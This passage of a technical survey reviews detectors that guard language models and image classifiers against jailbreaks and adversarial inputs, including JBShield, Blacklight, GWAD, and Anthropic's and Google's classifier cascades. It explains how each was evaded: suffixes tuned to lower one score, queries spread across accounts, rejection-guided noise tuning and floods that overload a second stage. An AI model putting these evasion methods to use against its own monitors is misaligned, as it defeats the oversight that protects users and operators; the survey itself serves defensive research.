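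Lowering the threshold to counter adaptive attacks causes more false alarms, particularly on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as Zhang and colleagues' example of a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. With thresholds set for about 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, Gradient Cuff flagged 12% of such prompts, HSF 32% and MTK only 2%, though a quarter of MTK's benign reference prompts were of this kind. Adding similar examples to Gradient Cuff's benign data lowered its false-alarm rate on such prompts to 8%, but also lowered its detection rate from 90% to 85%.

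### Breaking JBShield and attacking its replacement

JBShield calculates two scores from a prompt's activations, one for toxic content and one for signs of a jailbreak, each at a single layer. It flags the prompt only if both scores are high. The JBShield paper reports a 0% success rate for an adapted GCG attack on Llama 3-8B.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports a very different result on the same model. Derya and Sunar had white-box access and allowed up to 600 rounds of optimisation for each of 100 harmful requests. Their first attack aimed only to stop the model refusing, and at best 6% of its suffixes both worked and escaped detection. That result alone would have made JBShield look robust. Their second attack aimed only at the detector, and half of its suffixes succeeded at the best setting. The third combined the two goals and reached 53.4%.

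These percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no suffix. Over all 100 requests, the second and third attacks each succeeded on 47 at their best settings, so combining the goals did not increase the number of successes. Lowering the toxicity score was enough to evade JBShield, which flags an input only when both its toxicity and jailbreak scores are high. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every suffix from the combined attack.

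Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each type didn't help. Depending on the number of examples, 44% to 64% of the suffixes succeeded. Derya and Sunar ran the attack again after each recalibration, so these rates apply to an attacker who knows the new settings. They didn't test whether old suffixes still worked. JBShield also has a component that changes the activations to encourage a refusal, and 31% of the best attack's suffixes succeeded against it.

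Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), uses a "refusal direction", the average difference between the activations of harmful and harmless prompts. It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with this direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates how unusual this set of numbers, f, is:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

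Here μ is the average for a group of known prompts and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary together within that group. RTV calculates d once for the group of harmless prompts and once for the group of plain harmful ones, and flags the prompt if both values are too large. It lets plain harmful requests through because the model should refuse them without help.

With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, RTV caught all 164 test prompts from the combined attack on JBShield. With a threshold set for 1%, it caught 81%. Those prompts weren't adapted to RTV, so Derya and Sunar designed two new attacks with full knowledge of it. One succeeded on 4 of 100 requests and the other on 7. Derya and Sunar think that making the model comply conflicts with evading detection, because it pushes the activations away from the refusal direction in a way that harmless prompts don't.

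They also report that the better attack took about 13 times as many rounds as the one on JBShield, averaging 515 instead of 40. Many of those rounds were used on requests where the attack failed, since its successes took an average of only 181. An attacker who gave up early on difficult requests would need far fewer rounds.

The attack on RTV may not have been the strongest available either. Derya and Sunar tried five weights for the evasion goal on 20 requests, and the smallest worked best, so an even smaller one might have done better. They tested only Llama 3-8B. They also note that Bailey and colleagues had already defeated similar outlier detectors by optimising embeddings instead of tokens. An attacker might not need to adapt GCG, because RTV missed 42% of the 50 ordinary PAIR prompts it was tested on.

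### Who designed the attack

The next table brings together the tests based on adapted GCG. Two percentages in a row are for two models.

| Detector | Extra queries | Who designed the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | up to 110 | its own designers | 88.0% and 98.6% of prompts refused |
| MTK | 0 | its own designers | 76% and 85% detected |
| RTV | 0 | its own designers | at most 7% of attacks succeeded |
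| JBShield | 0 | its own designers | 0% of attacks succeeded |
| JBShield | 0 | the designers of RTV | 47% of attacks succeeded |
| HiddenDetect, SaP and HSF | 0 | the designers of MTK | 0% to 28% detected |
| GradSafe | 1 | the designers of MTK | 0% and 12% detected |

These results don't establish that extra queries make a detector more robust. Gradient Cuff, which uses extra queries, did much better than the detectors in the last two rows, against attacks that started from the same method and on the same two target models. But MTK and RTV also did well without extra queries, and every good result comes from a test by the detector's own designers. JBShield was tested both by its designers and by others, and it looked robust only in its designers' test.

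This can happen without bad faith. Designers may stop once their attack seems to have failed, while researchers proposing a replacement have a reason to keep improving their attack on the older detector. Failed attacks on other people's detectors are also less likely to be published. Zhang and colleagues list Gradient Cuff and SmoothLLM as robust to adaptive attack, but didn't include either in their own adaptive tests. Testing Gradient Cuff with a strong attack from another group would be more informative than its current figures.

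### Whether extra queries raise the attacker's cost

The main argument for extra queries is that a prompt has to evade detection on every disturbed copy. Under an any-hit rule with independent copies, a prompt with a 90% chance of evading detection on each copy gets past 50 of them only 0.5% of the time. But a prompt with a 99.9% chance gets past even 110 copies 90% of the time. An attacker who knows the detector can search for prompts this resistant without predicting which disturbances it will use. If such prompts exist and the attacker can find them, extra queries will catch few of them.

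A prompt can pass Gradient Cuff even if the model refuses some of its perturbed versions. If the model always answers the original and nine of ten perturbed versions but always refuses the tenth, the gradient length is about 320, below the Llama 2 threshold of 429. A second version that the model always refuses would raise the length to about 450 and trigger a flag. The Vicuna threshold is much stricter, and a single version refused in half of its replies is enough to trigger a flag. Even so, adapted PAIR did far better on Vicuna than on Llama 2, which suggests that how readily the model refuses matters more than how strict the threshold is.

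A white-box attacker who optimises over disturbances has to calculate gradients for every disturbed copy of a prompt. With ten copies and the original, the adapted GCG needs gradients for 11 versions instead of one, so each gradient calculation takes about 11 times as much computation. This is a substantial increase, but the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of copies. The attacker may need fewer disturbances than the detector uses, because copies of the same prompt often succeed or fail together. Earlier attacks on image detectors had already overcome this kind of randomness, including in a detector that made 30 random passes.

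The operator runs the detector's queries, so they don't add to a black-box attacker's query count. In Hu and colleagues' tests, ordinary PAIR made at most 60 attempts per request, in five parallel searches of 12 rounds. If the adapted version had the same limit, its 60 queries could have triggered up to 6,600 queries by Gradient Cuff. Doubling the detector's query budget would double the number of queries the operator runs for each attempt, but the attacker would need more attempts only if the extra detector queries made successful prompts harder to find.

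Measuring that effect requires varying the query budget and readapting the attack at each setting. No study appears to have done this, although it is the most direct test of whether extra queries make a detector robust. Hu and colleagues varied Gradient Cuff's budget from 20 to 110 queries, and Lin and colleagues allowed up to 300 in their search, but both measured detection on fixed attack sets. Their adaptive tests each used a single setting.

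The 35.6% refusal rate for adapted PAIR on Vicuna has no comparison at a lower query count, so the published results don't show how much protection the last 90 queries in Gradient Cuff add. If a 20-query version also had a refusal rate of about 36% against an attack adapted to it, the extra queries would add no protection against that attacker. If its refusal rate were 10%, they would add a great deal.

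## Detectors that watch a sequence of inputs

An attacker with black-box access usually has to send many similar inputs before one works. Unlike the detectors in earlier sections, which examine one input at a time, stateful detection looks for this search. It compares each new input with a stored history and flags it if it is too similar to earlier ones. This requires no extra queries to the target model, but the operator has to store past inputs and run the comparisons. A few of the attacker's queries also always get through before the history is long enough to raise an alarm.

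Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. NES, a common attack on them, has no access to the model's gradients and has to estimate them. It sends the classifier many copies of an image with different random noise, uses the answers to work out which changes favour the wrong label, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that successive images in such attacks were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs.

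### A history for each account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes an early detector of this kind. A small network converts each image into 256 numbers, which should hardly change if someone rotates or brightens the image. The detector then averages the distance from a new image to its 50 nearest neighbours in the same account's history. If the average is below a threshold, the operator bans the account and clears its history. Chen et al. set the threshold to give false alarms on 0.1% of training images sent in random order.

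The detector can't raise an alarm before the 51st image. In tests on CIFAR-10, the Boundary attack needed about 14,700 queries per adversarial image and triggered 288 alarms, while NES needed about 325,000 and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered one alarm per 51 queries, so the detector raised each alarm almost as soon as it could. The attacks still succeeded every time, but the attacker lost an account with each alarm.

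Chen and colleagues also tested "query blinding", in which the attacker alters each image before sending it so that successive images look less alike. The most effective version used a network trained to make varied copies of an image that keep its label. It succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms. When the detector compared raw pixels instead of the 256 numbers, the same attack set off only 12 alarms.

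Storage is cheap. An account that sent images for 100 hours at the highest rate Google's image service then allowed would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which would cost about $0.14 a month to store. The comparisons are a bigger problem, because they take longer as the number of stored images grows.

### Blacklight's fingerprints

Banning accounts achieves little if the attacker can easily open more. Blacklight therefore keeps one history for all accounts and rejects each flagged image without banning anyone. It processes an image in four steps:

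1. It rounds each pixel value to a coarse scale, which removes most tiny changes.
2. It puts the values in a single line and hashes every run of 20 neighbouring values together with a secret random value, the salt. A hash turns data into a random-looking number that is impractical to reverse. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the image's fingerprint.
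4. It flags the image if more than 25 of the 50 hashes match a single stored fingerprint.

Changing one pixel value alters at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes. Without the salt, the attacker can't tell which hashes are in the fingerprint.

Li and colleagues compared Blacklight with the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. ECO and HSJA are two further attacks, and HSJA is related to Boundary but faster.

| Attack | Attacker queries to first alarm, 2019 detector | Attacker queries to first alarm, Blacklight | Attacker queries flagged, 2019 detector | Attacker queries flagged, Blacklight |
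|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using probabilities | 52 | 2 | 1.8% | 98.4% |
| NES, using labels only | 52 | 2 | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| Boundary | 54 | 28 | 1.0% | 68.8% |
| ECO | 53 | 2 | 1.8% | 99.6% |
| HSJA | 52 | 6 | 1.7% | 96.4% |

The 2019 detector clears its history after each alarm, so it can't flag more than about one attacker query in 51. Attackers who kept going after an alarm succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time, but never succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 attacker queries. This comparison assumes that replacing a banned account costs nothing, which favours Blacklight.

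Blacklight's false-alarm rate was below 0.1% on standard test images. Searching 100,000 fingerprints took a few milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the time barely increased as the history grew because the detector looks up each hash in a table. At 32 bytes per hash, a fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, or 1.6 gigabytes per million images. Fingerprints are about three times the size of the 2019 detector's records but much faster to search.

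To limit storage, the operator clears the history about once a day. An attacker could stop at each rejection and resume after the next clearing, but the fastest attack would then take about three years. Blacklight also rejects an ordinary user who sends the same photograph twice, because exact copies have identical fingerprints.

### Using rejections to tune the attack

An attacker can also learn from each rejection that two images were too similar. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used this information in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* to build oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), a method for adapting existing black-box attacks.

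In an NES attack, for example, the attacker first sends 20 noisy copies of an image and counts the rejections. If too many are rejected, the attacker makes the noise stronger. Otherwise, the attacker makes it weaker. Ten rounds, or 200 queries, find roughly the weakest noise that avoids detection. The attacker then runs NES with noise of that strength, replacing any copy that the detector still rejects. OARS tunes the size of each step in the same way. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is running, and the detector stays on throughout.

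The table gives results against Blacklight, which had stopped all of these attacks in their ordinary form. Square and SurFree search at random instead of estimating a gradient, and QEBA is a variant of HSJA.

| Attack with OARS | Success, CIFAR-10 | Attacker queries, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNet | Attacker queries, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
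| HSJA | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

NES needs about 900 queries on CIFAR-10 without a detector, so Blacklight increased the number of queries by about 70%. At the prices of commercial image services, the extra queries cost less than a dollar per adversarial image. The largest increase was about $18, for HSJA on ImageNet. These figures include only successful attacks, so they understate the cost where half the attempts fail.

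Attackers could beat the 2019 detector without OARS. Feng and colleagues spread ordinary attacks over several accounts and succeeded at least 98% of the time. SurFree needed three accounts and HSJA needed 21, far fewer than the 288 alarms that Boundary had set off in 2019, mainly because newer attacks need fewer queries. An attacker can find out whether accounts share a history by resending a flagged image from a new account.

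Simple repairs to Blacklight did little to stop attacks. Lowering the similarity needed to flag an image raised the false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Even after adding PIHA, a detector that uses a different kind of image hash, the Square attack succeeded 95% of the time. An operator could hide rejections by returning random labels, but Feng and colleagues argue that an attacker could recognise these from their distribution. A random label could also give the attacker the misclassification they wanted.

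Detectors that compare images face a more general limit. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rates of these detectors and analyses the trade-off with false alarms. If an attacker spaces images further apart, the operator must either miss them or flag more ordinary images.

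### Detecting the pattern of the search

Two later detectors look for structure across many inputs, which OARS isn't designed to hide. *Query Provenance Analysis for Robust and Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack Defense* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; a different Li from the Blacklight paper) describes one of them, QPA, which links each new image to the most similar earlier one. An attacker samples around one point, moves and samples again, so an attack produces a large, tree-like group of linked images. QPA adds up the similarities within each group. If a total is unusually high, a small neural network checks whether the group has the shape of an attack.

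Attacks using OARS succeeded 4% of the time on average against QPA, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. QPA detects an attack after about 20 queries on average, compared with five for Blacklight. QPA's false-alarm rate was at most 0.18% in tests with ordinary attacks. However, its neural network was trained on examples of the same attack algorithms used to test it, so a new kind of search might be harder to detect.

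Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, study how each input differs from the one before. Suppose an attacker adds three independent random changes, u₁, u₂ and u₃, to the same image. The differences between successive inputs are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. With thousands of pixel values, the random changes have almost the same length r and are nearly at right angles to one another. The only large term in the product of the two differences is therefore −r², and each difference has a length of about √2·r. The cosine of the angle between them is

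cos ≈ −r² / (√2·r × √2·r) = −1/2

Park and colleagues found that the cosines peaked at −0.5 for HSJA but varied widely for ordinary images. Other attacks have their own peaks. Park and colleagues' detector, GWAD, makes a histogram of the last 256 cosines and passes it to a small neural network.

OARS probably fails against GWAD because the length r cancels out of the formula. Stronger noise makes the images less alike but leaves the cosine unchanged. As the noise in OARS-NES increased, Blacklight's detection rate fell from 99% to zero, while GWAD's stayed at 100%. The OARS versions of NES, HSJA and QEBA never succeeded against GWAD, and Square's succeeded 5% of the time. The comparison didn't include SurFree, which needed only 145 attacker queries against Blacklight on CIFAR-10. GWAD needs 258 inputs to fill its histogram, so very short attacks should be tested separately.

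GWAD raised false alarms on at most 0.03% of images from three standard datasets, but on 18% of similar images taken from successive film frames. Blacklight's rate on those frames was 25%, so either detector would be a poor choice for a service that processes video.

An attacker can also disrupt GWAD by sending unrelated images between the attacking ones. Two unrelated images per attacking image lowered the detection rate to about 80%, and ten lowered it to almost zero. Sending ten makes the attack 11 times as expensive, though a short attack could still cost only a few dollars. Park and colleagues therefore added a filter that compares a rough outline of each image with the last 100 and passes on only those with a match. This restored detection to over 99%, even with ten unrelated images per attacking image.

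The filter depends on similarity between images, which OARS learns to reduce. The 99% figure comes from inserting unrelated images alone, so a stronger test would combine these insertions with OARS. On a busy service, other users' images would also separate the attacker's inputs and could push them out of a shared list of 100. The operator could keep a separate list for each account, but the attacker could then spread the search over several accounts.

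Results for the same detector also vary between papers. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged 7% of SurFree's attacker queries in the QPA tests and 99% in the GWAD tests. In the GWAD tests, Park and colleagues ran each attack for its full budget of 5,000 attacker queries, and the later images in each run were probably much closer together. A high share of flagged queries over a run that long doesn't show that the detector would have stopped the attack before it first succeeded.

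### Attacks that leave no history

An attacker can avoid the search by preparing an adversarial image on another model and sending it once. Chen and colleagues tested this with a substitute classifier trained on the same data as the target. One attack raised the target's error rate from 7.8% to 59%, and another to 74%. Stateful detection can't flag either attack because it has only one input to examine.

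They suggest combining it with adversarial training. This reduced the target's error rates under the two attacks to 16% and 14%, but raised its error rate on ordinary images to 14.6%. An attacker who will accept any misclassified image doesn't need an attack algorithm. If the classifier is 92% accurate, about 13 ordinary images should be enough to find one.

### From images to text

Feng and colleagues ran a small test on a language model that classifies film reviews. The attack, TextFooler, removes words one at a time to find the important ones, then replaces those with synonyms. A text version of Blacklight reduced TextFooler's success rate from 100% to zero on 100 reviews. An adapted attack, which used rejections to decide how much to edit each review, succeeded 78% of the time but changed 20% of the words on average. Changing that many words could alter a review's meaning, so this result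 is weaker than those for images.

Jailbreak attacks on chat models vary in how much query history they leave. An attacker can run GCG on an open model and send only the finished prompt to a closed one, so the closed model's query history contains no search to detect. PAIR queries the target repeatedly, but it can reword the whole request each time, so a detector that compares fingerprints of the wording might not link the attempts. A detector that compares meanings could link them, but it might also flag honest users who rephrase a question after a refusal.

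## Staged detectors and systems in service

A staged detector, also known as a cascade, runs a check that uses little compute on every input and passes only those that look suspicious to a check that uses more, a step called escalation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described such detectors for their chat models, and some of the figures they report come from live traffic.

### What staging saves

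If the first stage costs c₁ per input, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share e of inputs, then

mean cost = c₁ + e · c₂

Suppose the first stage takes one query, the second takes 110, and 5% of inputs go to the second stage. The mean is 1 + 0.05 × 110, or 6.5 queries per input, about a seventeenth of the number needed to make 110 queries every time.

| Share escalated | Mean queries per input |
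|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 6.5 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 23 |
| 50% | 56 |

Early stopping inside an any-hit detector saves almost nothing on benign inputs, whereas staging clears most of them after the first check. Staging makes waiting times uneven, however, since 19 in 20 users wait for one query and the rest wait for 111.

### The first stage limits detection

If the first stage escalates a share d₁ of attacks and the second flags a share d₂ of those, the overall detection rate is d₁ · d₂. With d₁ at 90% and d₂ at 95%, the two stages together catch 85.5% of attacks. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise this above 90%, because it never receives the attacks that the first stage doesn't escalate.

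False-alarm rates also multiply across stages. If the first stage escalates 5% of benign inputs and the second flags a tenth of those, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.5%. The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses, because it sees only the inputs that the first stage escalates.

An attacker only has to get past the first check, which uses few queries. Suppose an operator put a perplexity filter in front of Gradient Cuff. Gradient Cuff alone led to refusals of about half the AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna, but in another test the filter caught none of them. With the filter at the threshold used in that test, the combined detector would also catch none, because no AutoDAN prompt would reach Gradient Cuff's 110-query check. A lower threshold for escalation would help, but escalating 20% of prompts instead of 5% would raise the mean number of queries per prompt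 from 6.5 to 23.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, started with an unstaged system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). One classifier, itself a language model, checks the prompt, and another checks the reply as Claude generates it and can stop it at any token. Both learn from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The main tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

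Anthropic invited 405 people to search for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer nearly all harmful questions in a domain, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none of which described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype they tested refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would make it unusable.

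The cost figures usually quoted for the system belong to a later version, which covered only chemical weapons. That version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, but human attackers had tested only the prototype, which did not have the same low cost. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader list of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

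Anthropic's later summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that a bug bounty did find one universal jailbreak. The two accounts probably describe different rounds of testing.

### Adding a second stage

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers had evaded separate checks of the prompt and the reply. For example, an attacker could tell Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless on its own. Such tricks can also make the model less capable. On hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

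Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades. The first uses a small language model to decide what to escalate. The second uses a probe, a very small classifier that takes Claude's activations as input.

| System | Compute, relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on live traffic |
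|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small model | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight test questions. All these figures are Anthropic's own.

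The first cascade provides a check on the cost formula. Its small model uses about a third as much compute as the second stage, and it escalates about 10% of traffic. The mean compute is therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 of a second-stage check. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report, so escalating less traffic would have saved little. Replacing the small model with a probe that uses almost no compute saved more. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the mean falls to about 0.055 of a second-stage check, an eighth of the first cascade's.

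The 3.5% in the table is a percentage of the compute used by the old pair of classifiers, not by the model. If the old pair added 23.7% to the model's compute, as the 2025 version did, the new cascade adds about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate because the old pair in this comparison used different classifiers from the 2025 version.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new cascade's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 2025 system used a different constitution. In their own table, the rate falls only from 0.073% for the old pair to 0.050% for the new cascade, and the first cascade's rate is lower than both. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the first cascade as the production system, so there are two sets of headline figures.

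The evidence on robustness is also less clear than the ranking suggests. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the cascade with a probe and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. At the first cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The test therefore doesn't show which cascade is more robust. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions between the earlier and later campaigns.

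Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade, but outside experts found one using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### Probes that reuse the model's own pass

For each token, Anthropic's probe joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list x and calculates

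p = σ(w · x + b)

where w and b are learned weights and σ converts the result into a probability. The model has already calculated x, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per number. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this at 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

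A single odd token could set off a false alarm, so Anthropic trains the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens and uses a running average in service. If the average passes a threshold, the second stage examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe's logit at 0.55 and the second classifier's at 0.45. An attacker who lowers the probe's score therefore makes escalation less likely and also lowers the final score if the exchange is escalated.

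Combining the two scores makes sense because the probe's errors overlap less with those of a separate language model than two language models' errors do with each other. This was measured on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, where the combination let fewer attacks through than either alone. But the attack set was fixed, and attacks adapted to the detector have defeated several other detectors that use activations. Those attackers had white-box access, which Claude's users don't have.

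*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This research informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The published tests cover prompts but not replies, and use activations from a single layer.

Kramár and colleagues' main difficulty was prompt length. A Gemini prompt can contain a million tokens, and a probe that averages over all of them misses a short harmful request. The probe they selected instead takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The table compares these two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify prompts.

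| | Averaging probe | Ten-token probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms, short coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

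Like an any-hit rule, keeping the highest score gives a longer prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. One variant that used the highest single-token score flagged 82% of long benign prompts.

Google's cascade uses a probe with two thresholds. It clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error are wide. The error measure is a weighted average in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

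Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the formula, escalating 8% of prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on all of them. To reach a fiftieth, the cascade would have to escalate only about 2% of prompts, or mostly short ones, since the second stage costs more on longer prompts.

These error rates come from curated test sets, and none of the attacks was tuned against the finished cascade. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

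### Thirty-seven malware detectors

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, studied the trade-off between speed and robustness by building 37 versions of a staged detector for Windows programs. Each version has three stages:

1. Signatures, which are known byte patterns and file hashes, settle familiar files almost instantly.
2. A static model examines the file without running it, which takes about 0.26 seconds.
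3. A dynamic model examines the file's behaviour in an emulator, which takes about 8.1 seconds.

A parameter δ controls which files go to the third stage, an emulator. If the second-stage static model gives a file a probability p of being malware, the detector clears it when p ≤ δ, flags it when p ≥ 1 − δ, and runs the emulator otherwise. Raising δ therefore reduces the number of emulator runs. Ponte and colleagues tried 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to 0.037, in each of three designs. The baseline design never clears a file at the second stage, so every benign file that the signatures don't recognise goes to the emulator.

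The baseline took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. Skipping the emulator did little harm to the detection of ordinary malware, and often improved it, because the dynamic model is less accurate than the static one. The version that was fastest to train still caught about 96% of malware, with a false alarm rate of about 1%.

The results changed under attack. Ponte and colleagues added harmless content to 700 malware files in ways that kept the programs working. For worst-case detection, they counted a file as missed if any of its altered versions evaded detection. The slow baseline was the most robust version of the detector in almost every test. Among the faster versions, robustness rose with δ and then fell, peaking at a δ of about 0.003 to 0.005.

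The fall at high δ happens because an attacker can succeed by fooling the static model alone. The poor results at low δ probably come from the weak dynamic model. A low δ also raises the threshold for flagging a file outright, so the detector leaves more decisions to the less accurate stage. An operator therefore can't assume that escalating more files makes a detector safer.

The third stage's training data also mattered. In one design, the dynamic model was trained only on files that the earlier stages had escalated. At the highest δ, this left 3,373 of the 67,611 training examples, and the model stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

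Attacks also slowed the detectors. The added content makes files larger, so static analysis takes longer, and files that the first two stages can't classify go on to the emulator. An attack can therefore use extra computing time even when the detector catches it.

The attackers in this study targeted only the first two stages, then tested the altered files on the full detector. Ponte and colleagues point out that an attack on the whole system would do at least as well, so the worst-case figures are upper limits on robustness.

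### Flooding the costly stage

An attacker could exploit the second stage by sending inputs designed to reach it. In the example with one query in the first stage and 110 in the second, 1,000 ordinary inputs require 6,500 queries in total. An input that always reaches the second stage requires 111, so adding 59 of them doubles the load. Doubling the load on a detector that makes 110 queries for every input would take 1,000 extra inputs. Staging reduces the total number of queries, but if the operator buys only enough capacity for the average load, a small number of these inputs can overwhelm the detector.

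The damage an attacker can do by forcing escalations depends on how much compute the second stage uses. If an attacker forced Anthropic's latest cascade to escalate every exchange, its compute use would rise about 18-fold, from roughly 0.8% of what the model itself uses to 15%. That would be a nuisance, but a second stage that needs 110 full replies per input could bring the service down. The attacker also has to pay for the inputs or find free accounts to send them from.

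Ponte and colleagues leave flooding for future research, so these figures are calculations rather than test results. Kramár and colleagues found a related attack by accident. Their automated search for jailbreaks counted a missing response as a success, and it began to produce prompts so long that they crashed the servers.

An operator has to decide in advance how to handle escalated inputs when the second stage is full. Letting them through would give an attacker a way past the detector, while rejecting them would block benign users whose inputs the first stage had escalated. Limiting how many escalations each account can trigger would help, though an attacker could still flood the second stage from several accounts.

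### What live traffic can measure

Very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure in a laboratory. Hu and colleagues tested Gradient Cuff on 100 benign prompts, so a single false alarm would give a rate of 1%. Anthropic's rate of 0.05% is one refusal in 2,000 exchanges, and measuring it takes many thousands of exchanges. The rate also depends on the mix of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues set the exchange classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, but it refused 0.038% of live traffic.

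Anthropic got the 0.05% figure by running the cascade for a month as a shadow deployment, meaning that it applied the detector to live traffic without acting on its verdicts. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so the false-alarm rate could be even lower. An operator can measure only on live traffic how many exchanges it will escalate, and therefore how much compute the second stage will use.

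Testing a complete system can also expose faults outside the detector. In the 2025 bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak worked only because a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

Live traffic can't show how many attacks a detector misses, because nobody has labelled the inputs it let through. A broken detector that never flagged anything would have a perfect refusal rate of zero. In a laboratory, the tester knows which inputs are attacks and can repeat the same attack with different thresholds or query budgets. Bug bounties combine some advantages of both, since participants adapt to the real system and the organisers know what the participants are trying to extract. But each campaign finds only a handful of successes, too few to compare similar systems.

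### Keeping a detector current

A detector that works at launch may get worse as attacks change. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's prompts and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

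Retraining the detector each week could prevent this, but people would normally have to label the new prompts. Piet and colleagues instead retrained the detector on its own labels. The table gives detection rates at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| First month only | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.7% |

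On these figures, keeping the detector current takes one month of human labels and weekly training of a model with three billion parameters. In practice it probably takes more. The benign prompts came from real users, but Piet and colleagues simulated most of the jailbreak traffic by sampling 76 jailbreak templates according to their popularity on a website. They also assumed that attackers wouldn't adapt to the detector. Self-labelling works when new attacks resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to recognise them, and an attacker who knows this can look for attacks that don't.

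Piet and colleagues built a separate, staged monitor for unfamiliar attacks. The first stage checks whether the model's reply to a prompt was harmful. If it was, a language model separates the harmful request from the jailbreak wording around it. The monitor then inserts ten other harmful requests into the same wording and runs them on a small model. It reports a jailbreak if the replies cover at least five kinds of harm. Only prompts that have already produced a harmful reply require these ten extra runs.

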